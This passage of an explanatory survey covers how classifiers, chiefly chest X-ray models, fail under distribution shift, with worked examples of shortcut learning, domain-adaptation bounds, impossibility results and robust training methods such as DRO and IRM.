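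| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network did better on the internal test but tended to do worse in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its AUCs are uncertain by about ±0.1. Even so, the drop from the internal test to Indiana was statistically significant for all four unbalanced groups, though not for the balanced one.

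A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but cropping it out would not have removed every clue. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

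A network trained and tested at a single hospital can still rely on shortcuts. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Some shortcuts work at every hospital. Zech and colleagues point out that many X-rays of a collapsed lung show the chest tube used to treat it. A network that detects the tube could pass tests everywhere and still miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

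### Same score, different behaviour

If a shortcut improves accuracy on the source distribution, every training run should pick it up. This seems to have happened in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used collection of fake and real news. The audit measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fake articles found, and has a maximum of 1. Over five random seeds, a small language model averaged 0.9999 in validation and 0.26 on topics it had not been trained on. It had learned signs of where the articles came from. It still ranked the new articles fairly well, and the best possible cut-off, chosen in hindsight, would have given an F1 score of 0.80.

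D'Amour and colleagues describe a different failure, in which the training data do not determine which features to use. Suppose that in the hospital's archive the P appeared on every image with pneumonia and on no others, and that the lungs also always showed clearly whether the patient had pneumonia. A classifier that reads the lungs and one that reads the letter would both have an empirical risk of zero, and which one training returns could depend on the random starting weights. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors with about the same risk on the source distribution. These predictors may behave differently on other distributions.

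"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports results for 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet with only the random seed changed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on the standard test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The standard score did not predict which copies would do better on the pixelated images. A stronger model, pretrained on far more photographs, showed the same pattern on images with altered contrast. But on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the standard deviation was only 0.2 points for ResNet-50 and 0.5 for the stronger model.

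The evidence from medical images is weaker. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in diabetics varied more in performance on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. Ten copies of a skin-disease model varied in accuracy within individual skin types, but chance could explain the variation for most types.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 models to work out whom a pronoun refers to, using five separately pretrained copies of the language model BERT. The models' accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but when a sentence mentioned a profession, some relied on gender stereotypes much more than others. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

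These results show that matching scores are not enough to establish reproducibility. Coakley and Gundersen measured how much the score varies between training runs, but here the models behave differently despite having similar scores. A second laboratory could reproduce a published accuracy to within a tenth of a point and still have a classifier that fails on images from another camera. A stress test, which uses inputs chosen to probe a particular weakness, is therefore valid only for the weights tested, and the hospital has to repeat it after retraining. If several copies have the same test score, the hospital can choose the one that does best on the stress test without giving up accuracy.

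A stress test also requires somebody to suspect the shortcut. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe models that were supposed to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but could often answer correctly after seeing only one of the two. Researchers found this by experimenting with the inputs. Lee and colleagues would like to find such faults by examining a model's internals, but they concede that current methods often fail when the data change.

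### Accuracy on the line

All this might suggest that test scores are nearly worthless for predicting performance on new data. The largest body of evidence against that view comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest neighbours and logistic regression to large neural networks, and tested each on its source distribution and on one or more target distributions. For many shifts, the two accuracies lay almost exactly on a line:

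$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target accuracy}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source accuracy}) + b$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, a model with 95% accuracy on the source would have about 87% on the target, and one with 98% would have about 94%. Both models lose accuracy, but the one with higher source accuracy is still more accurate on the target.

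The line fitted the results closely, explaining 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on the new ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues built, and 98.4% among 162 models on satellite images from later years. Training for longer, using more data or changing the settings moved a model along the line but not off it. Pretraining on other data sometimes changed the line, as it did for wildlife photographs from new cameras.

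This is compatible with the results on random seeds. Miller and colleagues' models differ greatly in accuracy, so a general trend is easy to see. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 have almost the same accuracy, so they show only the scatter around the trend. The test score remains a good guide where the scatter is small, as on ObjectNet, but where it is large, the score can separate a poor model from a good one but cannot rank two good ones.

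Miller and colleagues also report exceptions, one of which is close to the hospital's situation. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, models must detect breast cancer at a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this spread, but heavy use of artificially altered training images reduced it considerably.

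### When the relation reverses

Across models, better test scores can even go with worse performance on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced this effect by training models on data with wrong labels and features irrelevant to the task until the models fit every wrong label.

In one experiment, researchers trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region of the world was a shortcut to the label. With correct labels, source and target accuracy rose together despite the shortcut. When the researchers corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and the models fitted all of them, target accuracy fell as source accuracy rose. When the models did not fit the corrupted labels completely, for example because training stopped early, the relation was positive again, though weaker.

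The explanation involves memorisation. The relevant features of a mislabelled image point to the correct label, so a model can fit the wrong one only by using irrelevant details. Each detail has little effect on ordinary test images, but a shift can change many of them at once. Sanyal and colleagues proved a version of this for a classifier that adds up weighted features and answers "positive" if the sum is above zero. Suppose it uses $k$ irrelevant features, with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size, and the shift affects only irrelevant features. Let $\gamma$ be the average strength with which the shift pushes against the weights, $\sigma$ a measure of how much the shift varies, and $C$ the largest sum for any positive answer. If $C \le k\tau\gamma$, the shift turns a positive answer into a negative one with probability at least

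$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right)$$

With invented values of $\tau = 0.5$, $M = \gamma = \sigma = 1$ and $C = 5$, this is 46% for 20 irrelevant features and more than 99.9% for 100. Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help, because a larger training set with the same share of wrong labels contains more of them to memorise. In simulations with such a classifier, more data always raised accuracy on the source, but when some labels were wrong, it also lowered accuracy on the target.

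Few real archives can have labels corrupted as often as with a probability of 0.5, but wrong labels are common in medical imaging. Zech and colleagues, for instance, had to rely largely on labels from software that extracted diagnoses from radiologists' reports.

### Were the benchmarks well chosen?

The straight lines may partly reflect which shifts researchers chose to study. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most leading benchmarks do not change the shortcuts in a way that makes relying on them harmful. The hospital where the P helped less but still helped would be such a benchmark, because a classifier that uses the letter is more accurate on both the source and the target than one that ignores it. Testing there would not expose the danger of relying on the letter. They derive conditions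 under which a shift does expose reliance on shortcuts, and prove that the strong positive relation between source and target accuracy disappears under those conditions. They recommend basing future benchmarks on natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined subsets of the data in existing benchmarks. They trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays from four collections (the source) and tested them on a fifth (the target). Over all 71,433 target images, the correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86. They then searched for a subset of target images on which the correlation was as low as possible, and found 55,000 images, 77% of the total, on which it was −0.60, meaning that models with better test scores on the source data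 tended to do worse on these images.

Searching for a negative correlation makes one easier to find, so the researchers checked the result on models that had played no part in the search. It held, even for models with a different type of architecture. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was near zero for the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. In a collection of photographs, drawings and sketches, however, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the images. The method also needs labelled target images and hundreds of trained models. It doesn't give a hospital a simple description of the patients at risk, although some conditions were more common in the X-ray subset.

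Some methods try to estimate a model's accuracy on new data without any labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that they fail when the data consists of subgroups with strong shortcuts, but work much better on subgroups without strong shortcuts.

A hospital can therefore use test scores to rule out weak models if the shift is mild and leaves the shortcuts roughly as useful as before. To choose between two strong models, it needs to test them on labelled images from the place where they will be used, and compare the results separately for different groups of patients.

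### Large pretrained models

Models trained on huge and varied datasets might depend less on any one shortcut, but standard benchmarks are poorly suited to testing this. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the domains in these benchmarks are not well separated and that the benchmarks are too easy for large models, whose training data may have included the test images.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, instead started from 11,225 image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. They used GPT-4o and then human reviewers to pick out errors that a shortcut seemed to explain. In one example, somebody holding an umbrella leads a model to answer that it is raining, although the sun is visible. For each error, they generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept 124 cases in which the feature lowered the accuracy of at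 least one of three models by 30 points or more.

All 15 models tested did worse than guessing on the 124 original questions. This overstates their weakness, because the questions came from the errors of one of those models and were kept only if they misled at least one of three models. The models did somewhat better on the generated images with the misleading feature. The best model, o4-mini, correctly answered 51% of the questions about those images, compared with 82% of ordinary questions from the same sources. Guessing would give 41%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures do not describe current ones.

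Warning the models about misleading features helped moderately. Further training on the generated images raised one small model's accuracy from 35% to 78% on kinds of shortcut not included in that training, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 points. Shortcuts often give the right answer, since most people holding umbrellas are in the rain, so a model that learns to rely on them less gets some of those questions wrong.

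*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested software that detects malicious instructions to language models. The detectors, built on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, were 8.4 points less accurate on whole datasets left out of training than on the usual test. The signals that identified a dataset overlapped with those that identified malicious text, and none of seven standard remedies closed the gap.

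## What can be guaranteed when the data change?

A guarantee about a target distribution needs an assumption that limits how far the target can differ from the source. Which assumption is reasonable depends on what has changed.

### Types of shift

The distribution of images and diagnoses factors as $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ or as $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$. The usual names for shifts depend on which factor changes.

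In a covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes but $p(y \mid x)$ does not. The hospital might begin to admit more elderly patients, so the classifier receives more images of frail chests, but a given image is as likely to show pneumonia as before.

In a label shift, $p(y)$ changes but $p(x \mid y)$ does not. During a bad flu winter, for example, the share of patients with pneumonia might rise from 5% to 20%, while the disease looks the same on an X-ray. The probability of pneumonia given the same image then rises too. If an image is four times as common among patients with pneumonia as among the others, then by Bayes' rule the probability of pneumonia is 17% before the winter and 50% during it.

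In a concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ itself changes. Radiologists might adopt a broader definition of pneumonia, under which a faint shadow they used to ignore counts as a case. A shortcut can cause a concept shift too. If staff start using portable scanners for routine checks, the same unclear lungs with the same "P" in the corner indicate pneumonia less often. (Label shift also changes $p(y \mid x)$, but Bayes' rule can correct for it once the new share of cases is known.)

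In a subgroup shift, the proportions of the groups change while the distribution within each group stays the same. The change from one scanner to another is an example. If one can tell from an image which scanner took it, the change is also a covariate shift.

### Reweighting the old test images

Suppose the hospital expects the new scanner's share of images to rise from 10% to 60%. If the error rate for each scanner stays fixed, the overall error rises from 2% to $0.4 \times 1\% + 0.6 \times 11\% = 7\%$.

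The hospital can work this out from its old test set by giving each image a weight equal to how much more common such images will be, $w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, where $S$ stands for source and $T$ for target. Old-scanner images get a weight of $0.4/0.9 \approx 0.44$ and new-scanner images a weight of $0.6/0.1 = 6$. The 90 errors on old-scanner images then count as 40 and the 110 on new-scanner images as 660, which makes 700 in 10,000, or 7%. This is importance weighting, and it rests on the identity

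$$R_T(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_S}\big[w(x)\,\ell((x,y),h)\big]$$

The same weights can be used in the training loss or in conformal prediction, which outputs sets that contain the true label with a chosen probability.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few images now count for most of the result. A common rule of thumb gives the effective number of images:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{10{,}000^2}{9{,}000 \times 0.44^2 + 1{,}000 \times 6^2} \approx 2{,}650$$

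The 95% margin grows from about 0.3 percentage points to about 1.2. If only 100 of the test images had come from the new scanner, each would have a weight of 60, and the effective number of test images would be about 280.

Importance weighting works only if the relation between image and diagnosis is the same in source and target, and every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. Concept shift breaks the first condition. If the radiologists broaden their definition of pneumonia, the weights do not change, because they depend only on the images, and the estimate stays at 7% whatever the true error is. The second condition fails if the archive contains no new-scanner images. Their weight would be 0.6 divided by zero, and an estimate from the remaining images would be 1%.

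### Bounds based on the difference between distributions

Another approach adds a penalty to the source error that depends on how different the two distributions are. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, start with a simple bound of this kind. Let $f_S(x)$ and $f_T(x)$ be the probability of pneumonia given image $x$ in the source and the target. Then

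$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + d_1(p_S,p_T) + \min\big\{\mathbb{E}_S|f_S - f_T|,\ \mathbb{E}_T|f_S - f_T|\big\}$$

The last term measures concept shift. The middle term, $d_1$, is twice the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under the two distributions of images. The event "this image comes from the new scanner" has a probability of 10% in the source and 60% in the target, so $d_1$ is 1 and the bound is 102%. A version in *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) uses half this distance, which would give 52%. Both bounds are far above the true 7%, because the distance covers every difference between the distributions, whether or not it affects the classifier's errors. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues add that nobody can estimate $d_1$ accurately from a finite sample without further assumptions.

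Their main result therefore considers only differences that the model class $\mathcal{H}$ can pick up:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} = 2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\Big|\Pr_S[h(x)\neq h'(x)] - \Pr_T[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\Big|$$

$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h'\in\mathcal{H}}\big[R_S(h') + R_T(h')\big]$$

The joint error $\lambda$ is small if a single hypothesis $h^*$ does well on both distributions. The proof compares $h$ with this $h^*$. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. They disagree on the target at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ more often than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound.

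In the invented example, suppose the class contains the rival classifier that errs on 2% of the images from each scanner, so $\lambda$ is at most 4 points. Suppose also that, for any two classifiers in the class, the share of images on which they disagree differs by at most 20 points between the two scanners. The shift moves half of all images from one scanner to the other, so half the divergence is at most 10 points. The bound is then 2% + 10% + 4% = 16%.

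The hospital can estimate the divergence without any diagnoses. It labels archive images 0 and new images 1 and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The better the classifier does this, the larger the divergence. Finding the best such classifier is usually computationally intractable, so a failed attempt does not prove that the distributions are close. If the classifier succeeds, the divergence is large and the bound is useless. Zech and colleagues' network recognised the hospital in more than 99.9% of images. For a class containing such networks, that accuracy would put half the divergence near its maximum of 100 points. Estimating the divergence from samples also adds a term to the bound that grows with the VC dimension, which is very large for deep networks.

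Some developers try to reduce the divergence by training a network's early layers to produce features with the same distribution at both hospitals. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, des Combes and colleagues (2019) constructed a case in which the features match exactly and the source error is small, but the classifier still fails on the target. They also proved a lower bound on the joint error of any method of this kind. Matching the features forces errors when the disease rates differ. In Zech and colleagues' data, the share of images labelled as pneumonia was 33 percentage points higher at Mount Sinai than at the NIH. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, the classifier reports pneumonia equally often at both, so its error rates at the two hospitals must add up to at least 33 points.

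### The Wasserstein bound

The bounds so far treat two slightly different images as simply different. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ takes similarity into account: it is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move images to turn one distribution into the other. If there is no concept shift and the expected loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between images, then

$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + L\,W_1(p_S,p_T)$$

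The number $L$ is a Lipschitz constant. The 0/1 loss has none because it jumps between 0 and 1, so suppose the hospital uses the absolute difference between the predicted probability and the true label. Suppose also, with invented figures throughout, that this loss averages 0.03 in the archive and that half of all images move from the old scanner to the new one. If each new-scanner image lies within 0.4 units of a matching old one, $W_1$ is at most $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. With $L = 0.3$, the average loss on the target is at most $0.03 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.09$.

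This bound works even if the archive has no images from the new scanner, as long as it has similar images. But $L$ must be small, and a large network's output can change sharply between similar images. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) uses the same distance as the bound, and trains for the worst distribution within a given distance of the data.

### Measuring concept shift

The concept-shift term in Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues' first bound, $\mathbb{E}_T|f_S - f_T|$, is not well defined when the archive does not contain the new cases. Suppose the archive holds only old-scanner images and the hospital then switches completely to the new scanner. The term compares the probability of pneumonia given a new-scanner image after the switch with the probability given the same image in the archive. No such image occurs in the archive, so the second probability can be any number from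 0 to 1. If we average over the archive images instead, the probability after the switch can be any number, because no old-scanner images occur then.

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that this makes the term ill-defined whenever the supports differ (roughly, when some inputs are possible in only one of the distributions). Their alternative compares each source image with similar target images. They first find the cheapest plan for moving the source images onto the target images, with a small extra penalty that ensures there is only one such plan. The cost of the plan, $S_{\text{cov}}$, measures covariate shift. Concept shift, $S_{\text{cpt}}$, is the average distance between the label distributions of the images that the plan pairs up. If an old-scanner image has an 8% probability of pneumonia and its new-scanner partner 10%, the pair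 contributes 0.02. The resulting bound is

$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + L_h L'_\ell\, S_{\text{cov}} + L_\ell\, S_{\text{cpt}}$$

$L_h$ bounds how fast the model's output changes with the input, $L'_\ell$ bounds how fast the loss changes with the output, and $L_\ell$ bounds how fast the loss changes with the label. For the absolute loss, $L'_\ell$ and $L_\ell$ are both 1. Without the extra penalty, $S_{\text{cov}}$ is the Wasserstein distance.

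These quantities are hard to estimate when there are many features, because even two samples from the same distribution look far apart. The error shrinks roughly as $N^{-1/d}$ for $N$ examples with $d$ features, so with 20 features, halving it takes about a million times as much data. Chen and Xia correct for this by splitting each sample in two and subtracting the distance between the halves.

Noisy labels inflate the estimate of concept shift. If two paired images each have a 50% chance of pneumonia, their labels differ half the time, which looks like a concept shift although nothing has changed. Chen and Xia show that the unpredictability of the labels limits this overestimate.

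Their first experiment used data from a competition to predict the temperature at which enzymes lose their structure. They trained a small network on 60 families of enzymes and tested it on each of 120 other families. The estimated bounds were mostly just above the measured errors, and most of the difficulty came from concept shift. On ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with misleading colours, the estimates tracked the test error throughout training. They were much looser on PACS, a collection of photographs, drawings and sketches, though they still rose and fell with the error. In simulations where the older kind of bound could be computed, the new one became tighter as the shifts grew.

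For both sets of images, Chen and Xia measured the shift in the features that enter the network's last layer, because the Lipschitz constant of an entire large network is hard to determine. The concept-shift estimate also requires labelled target examples. A hospital that has these can measure its classifier's error directly, so the bound seems more useful for explaining a drop in performance than for predicting one.

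### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Suppose some images from the new scanner show a faint haze that never appears in the archive. The haze could be an early sign of pneumonia or a harmless effect of the scanner. Both possibilities are compatible with every diagnosis in the archive and with any number of unlabelled images from the new scanner, so no training algorithm can determine from these data which is true. A classifier that labels 90% of the hazy images correctly in one case labels only 10% correctly in the other.

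Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, turned this argument into two theorems. They considered three assumptions:

- Covariate shift: the relation between input and label does not change.
- Small divergence: the source and target inputs look alike to the model class.
- Small joint error: some hypothesis in the class does well on both distributions.

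By the bound above, small divergence and small joint error are together enough for a guarantee, but covariate shift with only one of them is not. In the second case, for any algorithm and any sample sizes, there is a target distribution on which the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of an error rate of 50% or more.

An example with closely spaced points on a line shows that covariate shift and small divergence are not enough. The source uses only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target uses only the even-numbered ones. The model class consists of classifiers that cut the line at one place. Such classifiers can barely separate the two sets of points, so the divergence is tiny. Covariate shift also holds, because no point occurs in both distributions and so none can change its label. Yet the even-numbered points could all be labelled 0 or all be labelled 1. If they are all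 labelled 1, no classifier in the class does well on both distributions, so the joint error is large.

Reweighting can make predictions worse. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues give a pair of examples, retold here with X-rays. Each image has a score between 0 and 1, spread evenly in the archive, and the classifier reports pneumonia above some cut-off. In the archive, patients with scores between 0.7 and 0.9 have pneumonia and all others are healthy. ERM chooses a cut-off of 0.7, which is wrong only for the 10% of scores above 0.9, whereas never reporting pneumonia would be wrong for 20%. At the new hospital, every score is above 0.9. Reweighting the archive to match the new hospital's scores produces a classifier that calls all these patients healthy. With the same training data, reweighting cuts the error from 100% to 0% if the new patients are healthy, as in the archive, but raises it from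 0% to 100% if they have pneumonia.

The second case is a concept shift, but reusing the odd and even points within the top tenth of the scores makes covariate shift hold in both cases. Requiring every target input to be possible in the source doesn't help in practice either, because an input's probability there could be so small that it never appears in a real archive. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, proved that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, though in some settings most of these examples can be unlabelled.

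Each way around the impossibility assumes something about the target labels. Importance weighting requires that the relation between image and diagnosis stay the same and that the source data include enough examples of every kind of target case. The Wasserstein bound requires similar images to have similar labels in both distributions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues' bound requires a small joint error. Unlabelled images can show how far the inputs have moved, but they cannot confirm any of these assumptions.

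A random sample of labelled target images avoids the problem. If the classifier gets 35 of 500 such images wrong, the exact 95% interval for its error rate runs from about 5% to 10%, whatever kind of shift has occurred. The hospital would have to repeat the check as the data drift further.

Labelled target images can also help with training. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues minimise a mixture of the two empirical risks, with weight $\alpha$ on the target and $1-\alpha$ on the source. This multiplies the penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda$ by $1-\alpha$, but a large $\alpha$ makes the result depend heavily on the few target examples. In their sentiment classification experiments, intermediate values of $\alpha$ worked better than training on either dataset alone or weighting every example equally.

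### How many hospitals are enough?

A supplier that wants to sell a classifier to hundreds of hospitals cannot collect labelled images from all of them before training, but it can test the finished classifier at a random sample of them. If the error is acceptable at all of three sampled hospitals, the supplier can be 95% confident only that the classifier fails at no more than 63% of all the hospitals. Lowering this bound to 5% requires acceptable error at all of 59 sampled hospitals.

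Training needs more, because the supplier picks the classifier for its performance at the hospitals already sampled. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, assume that some hypothesis in the class has an error comfortably below a threshold $\tau$ at every hospital. They choose the hypothesis with the lowest worst-case error over $n$ sampled hospitals. ERM on the pooled data can fail here. Suppose one hypothesis errs on 30% of cases at every hospital, while another makes no errors at half the hospitals and errs on 50% of cases at the rest. ERM selects the second because its average error is 25%.

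The number of hospitals needed depends on the domain shattering dimension $G$. This is the size of the largest set of hospitals for which, however one divides the set into two groups, some hypothesis has an error below $\tau - \alpha$ throughout the first group and above $\tau$ throughout the second. Here $\alpha$ is a chosen margin, unrelated to the mixing weight above. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of all hospitals at which the chosen hypothesis exceeds $\tau$ is at most of order

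$$\frac{G\log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

If the dimension is 5 and the tolerated failure rate is 5%, about 100 hospitals are needed, ignoring constants and logarithms. Dwork, Hu and Shao also prove a nearly matching lower bound, for a slightly larger family of hospitals. The dimension is 1 if all the hospitals are sufficiently similar. It is never much larger than the VC dimension, but for deep networks that limit is too high to be useful.

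Rural hospitals may not resemble a random draw from the large ones that supply the data. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, therefore let an adversary choose both the training hospitals and the new one. No absolute guarantee is then possible, since all the training hospitals could be identical and the new one completely different. Their weaker guarantee compares the learned classifier with every hypothesis in the class whose error is at most $\beta$ at each of the $k$ training hospitals. At the new hospital, the classifier must do about as well as the worst of these.

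If at least one hypothesis has an error of at most $\alpha < \beta$ at every training hospital, the number of labelled examples needed in the worst case is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\,k\,\big(d + \log(1/\delta)\big)$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension. If the comparison also includes hypotheses that exceed $\beta$ at up to a share $\gamma$ of the training hospitals, $1/\gamma$ replaces $k$. With $\gamma = 1\%$, this cuts the requirement tenfold for 1,000 hospitals but saves nothing for 100.

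The relaxed version can include classifiers that rely on shortcuts. Suppose 99 of 100 training hospitals print a "P" mainly on images of very ill patients, and one uses portable scanners for everybody. A classifier that relies on the letter might do well at the 99 and fail at the last. The strict comparison excludes this classifier, but the relaxed one includes it when $\gamma = 1\%$. The guarantee for a new hospital can then be no better than this classifier's performance there.

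Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu also found that, in the worst case, a small labelled sample from the new hospital does not reduce the number of source examples needed until it is nearly large enough to train a classifier without any source data. This result applies to choosing among all the hypotheses in a class, but checking one finished classifier takes far fewer labels. The 500 images above would be enough to show that its error is below 10%.

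## Does training for the worst case beat ordinary training?

Dwork, Hu and Shao choose the hypothesis whose highest error at any hospital is lowest. This is one of several ways to train a predictor to handle a shift in distribution. Such methods usually give up some accuracy on the source distribution, so their value depends on how much the target distribution differs from it.

Suppose the supplier offers the hospital two versions of its classifier (the figures are invented, as before). Model A is the familiar one, which errs on 1% of old-scanner images and 11% of new-scanner images. Model B errs on 3% and 5%. If new-scanner images make up a share $q$ of the total, the overall errors are

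$$R_A = 1\% + 10\%\cdot q, \qquad R_B = 3\% + 2\%\cdot q$$

These are equal at $q = 25\%$. At the present share of 10%, A errs on 2% of images and B on 3.2%. After a complete switch to the new scanner, A errs on 11% and B on 5%. Choosing B over A raises the hospital's error rate by 1.2 percentage points today and lowers it only if the new scanner's share passes 25%.

### Changing the objective

ERM would choose A. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the average loss on the training data with the worst average loss over a set of nearby distributions:

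$$\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\ \sup_{Q:\,d(Q,\hat{P})\le r}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell((x,y),h)\big]$$

Here $\hat{P}$ is the empirical distribution, which gives each of the $m$ training examples a weight of $1/m$. The developer chooses the distance measure $d$ and the radius $r$ before training. When $r = 0$, the formula reduces to ERM.

One family of distances, the f-divergences, allows $Q$ only to reweight the training examples. If $Q$ gives example $i$ the weight $q_i$, the divergence is $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i f(mq_i)$ for some convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. The function $f(t)=t\ln t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $f(t)=|t-1|/2$ gives the total variation distance, which is the total weight moved from some examples to others.

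With the 0/1 loss, this kind of DRO never prefers B, however large the radius. At a total variation radius of 0.15, the worst $Q$ for each model moves 15 percentage points of weight from images the model gets right to images it gets wrong. That raises A's error to 17% and B's to 18.2%, and A stays ahead at every other radius until both errors reach 100%. The worst case can add weight to any images the model gets wrong, which is much broader than adding more images from the new scanner. A smooth training loss can change the choice, but the set still contains many shifts that the hospital has no reason to expect.

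With the Wasserstein distance, $Q$ can also contain altered examples, so it can cover images from a scanner that is missing from the archive, provided they resemble the old ones. Nobody can search all such distributions directly. Villuendas, Besançon and Malick (2026), in *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization*, start from an equivalent problem:

$$\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\ \inf_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \Big\{\lambda r + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sup_{z}\big[\ell(z,h) - \lambda\,c(z_i,z)\big]\Big\}$$

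For each training example $z_i$, the method looks for the altered version $z$ with the highest loss after subtracting a penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the size of the alteration, $c$. The multiplier $\lambda$ keeps the average size within the radius. Adversarial training also trains on altered inputs, but usually limits each alteration separately. Even the penalised version is often hard to solve. *DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a software library with 14 variants of the method, offers exact solutions for linear and kernel models but only approximations for decision trees and neural networks.

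Group DRO considers only shifts in the proportions of known groups, such as the two scanners:

$$\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\ \max_{g}\ \hat{R}_g(h)$$

where $\hat{R}_g$ is the average loss on group $g$. No mixture of groups can have a higher average loss than its worst group, so this covers every possible mixture. It chooses B, whose worst-group error is 5% against A's 11%. The developer needs no radius, but has to know the group of every training example. If the hospital is sure that the new scanner's share will stay below some limit, it can restrict the mixtures accordingly, and the method then chooses B only if that limit is above 25%.

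Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, instead tries to remove shortcuts. It splits the network into a feature extractor $\Phi$ and a final layer $w$, and requires the same final layer to be the best one in every environment $e$, for example at every hospital:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e}\hat{R}_e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'}\hat{R}_e(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

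In the earlier example, when the lungs alone give even odds of pneumonia, an X-ray that also has the portable scanner's "P" in the corner has a 75% chance of showing pneumonia at the first hospital and a 62.5% chance at the second. If $\Phi$ includes the letter, no single final layer gives the right probability at both hospitals, so IRM has to leave the letter out. The constraint would not exclude the letter if every training hospital used portable scanners in the same way. The constraint can also exclude signs of disease when pneumonia is more common at one hospital than another, because the probability that the same shadow is pneumonia then differs between them.

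Last-layer retraining changes less. The developer trains a network by ERM, freezes its feature extractor and fits a new final layer on a small set $B$ with equal weight for each of $G$ groups:

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B_g}\ell\big((x,y),\,w\circ\Phi\big)$$

Only this small set needs group labels. The method relies on ERM having learned useful features of the lungs alongside the shortcut, because a new final layer cannot supply missing features.

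Robust satisficing drops the radius. The developer names an acceptable average loss $\tau$, and training finds the model whose loss exceeds $\tau$ most slowly as the distribution moves away from the data. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, write it as

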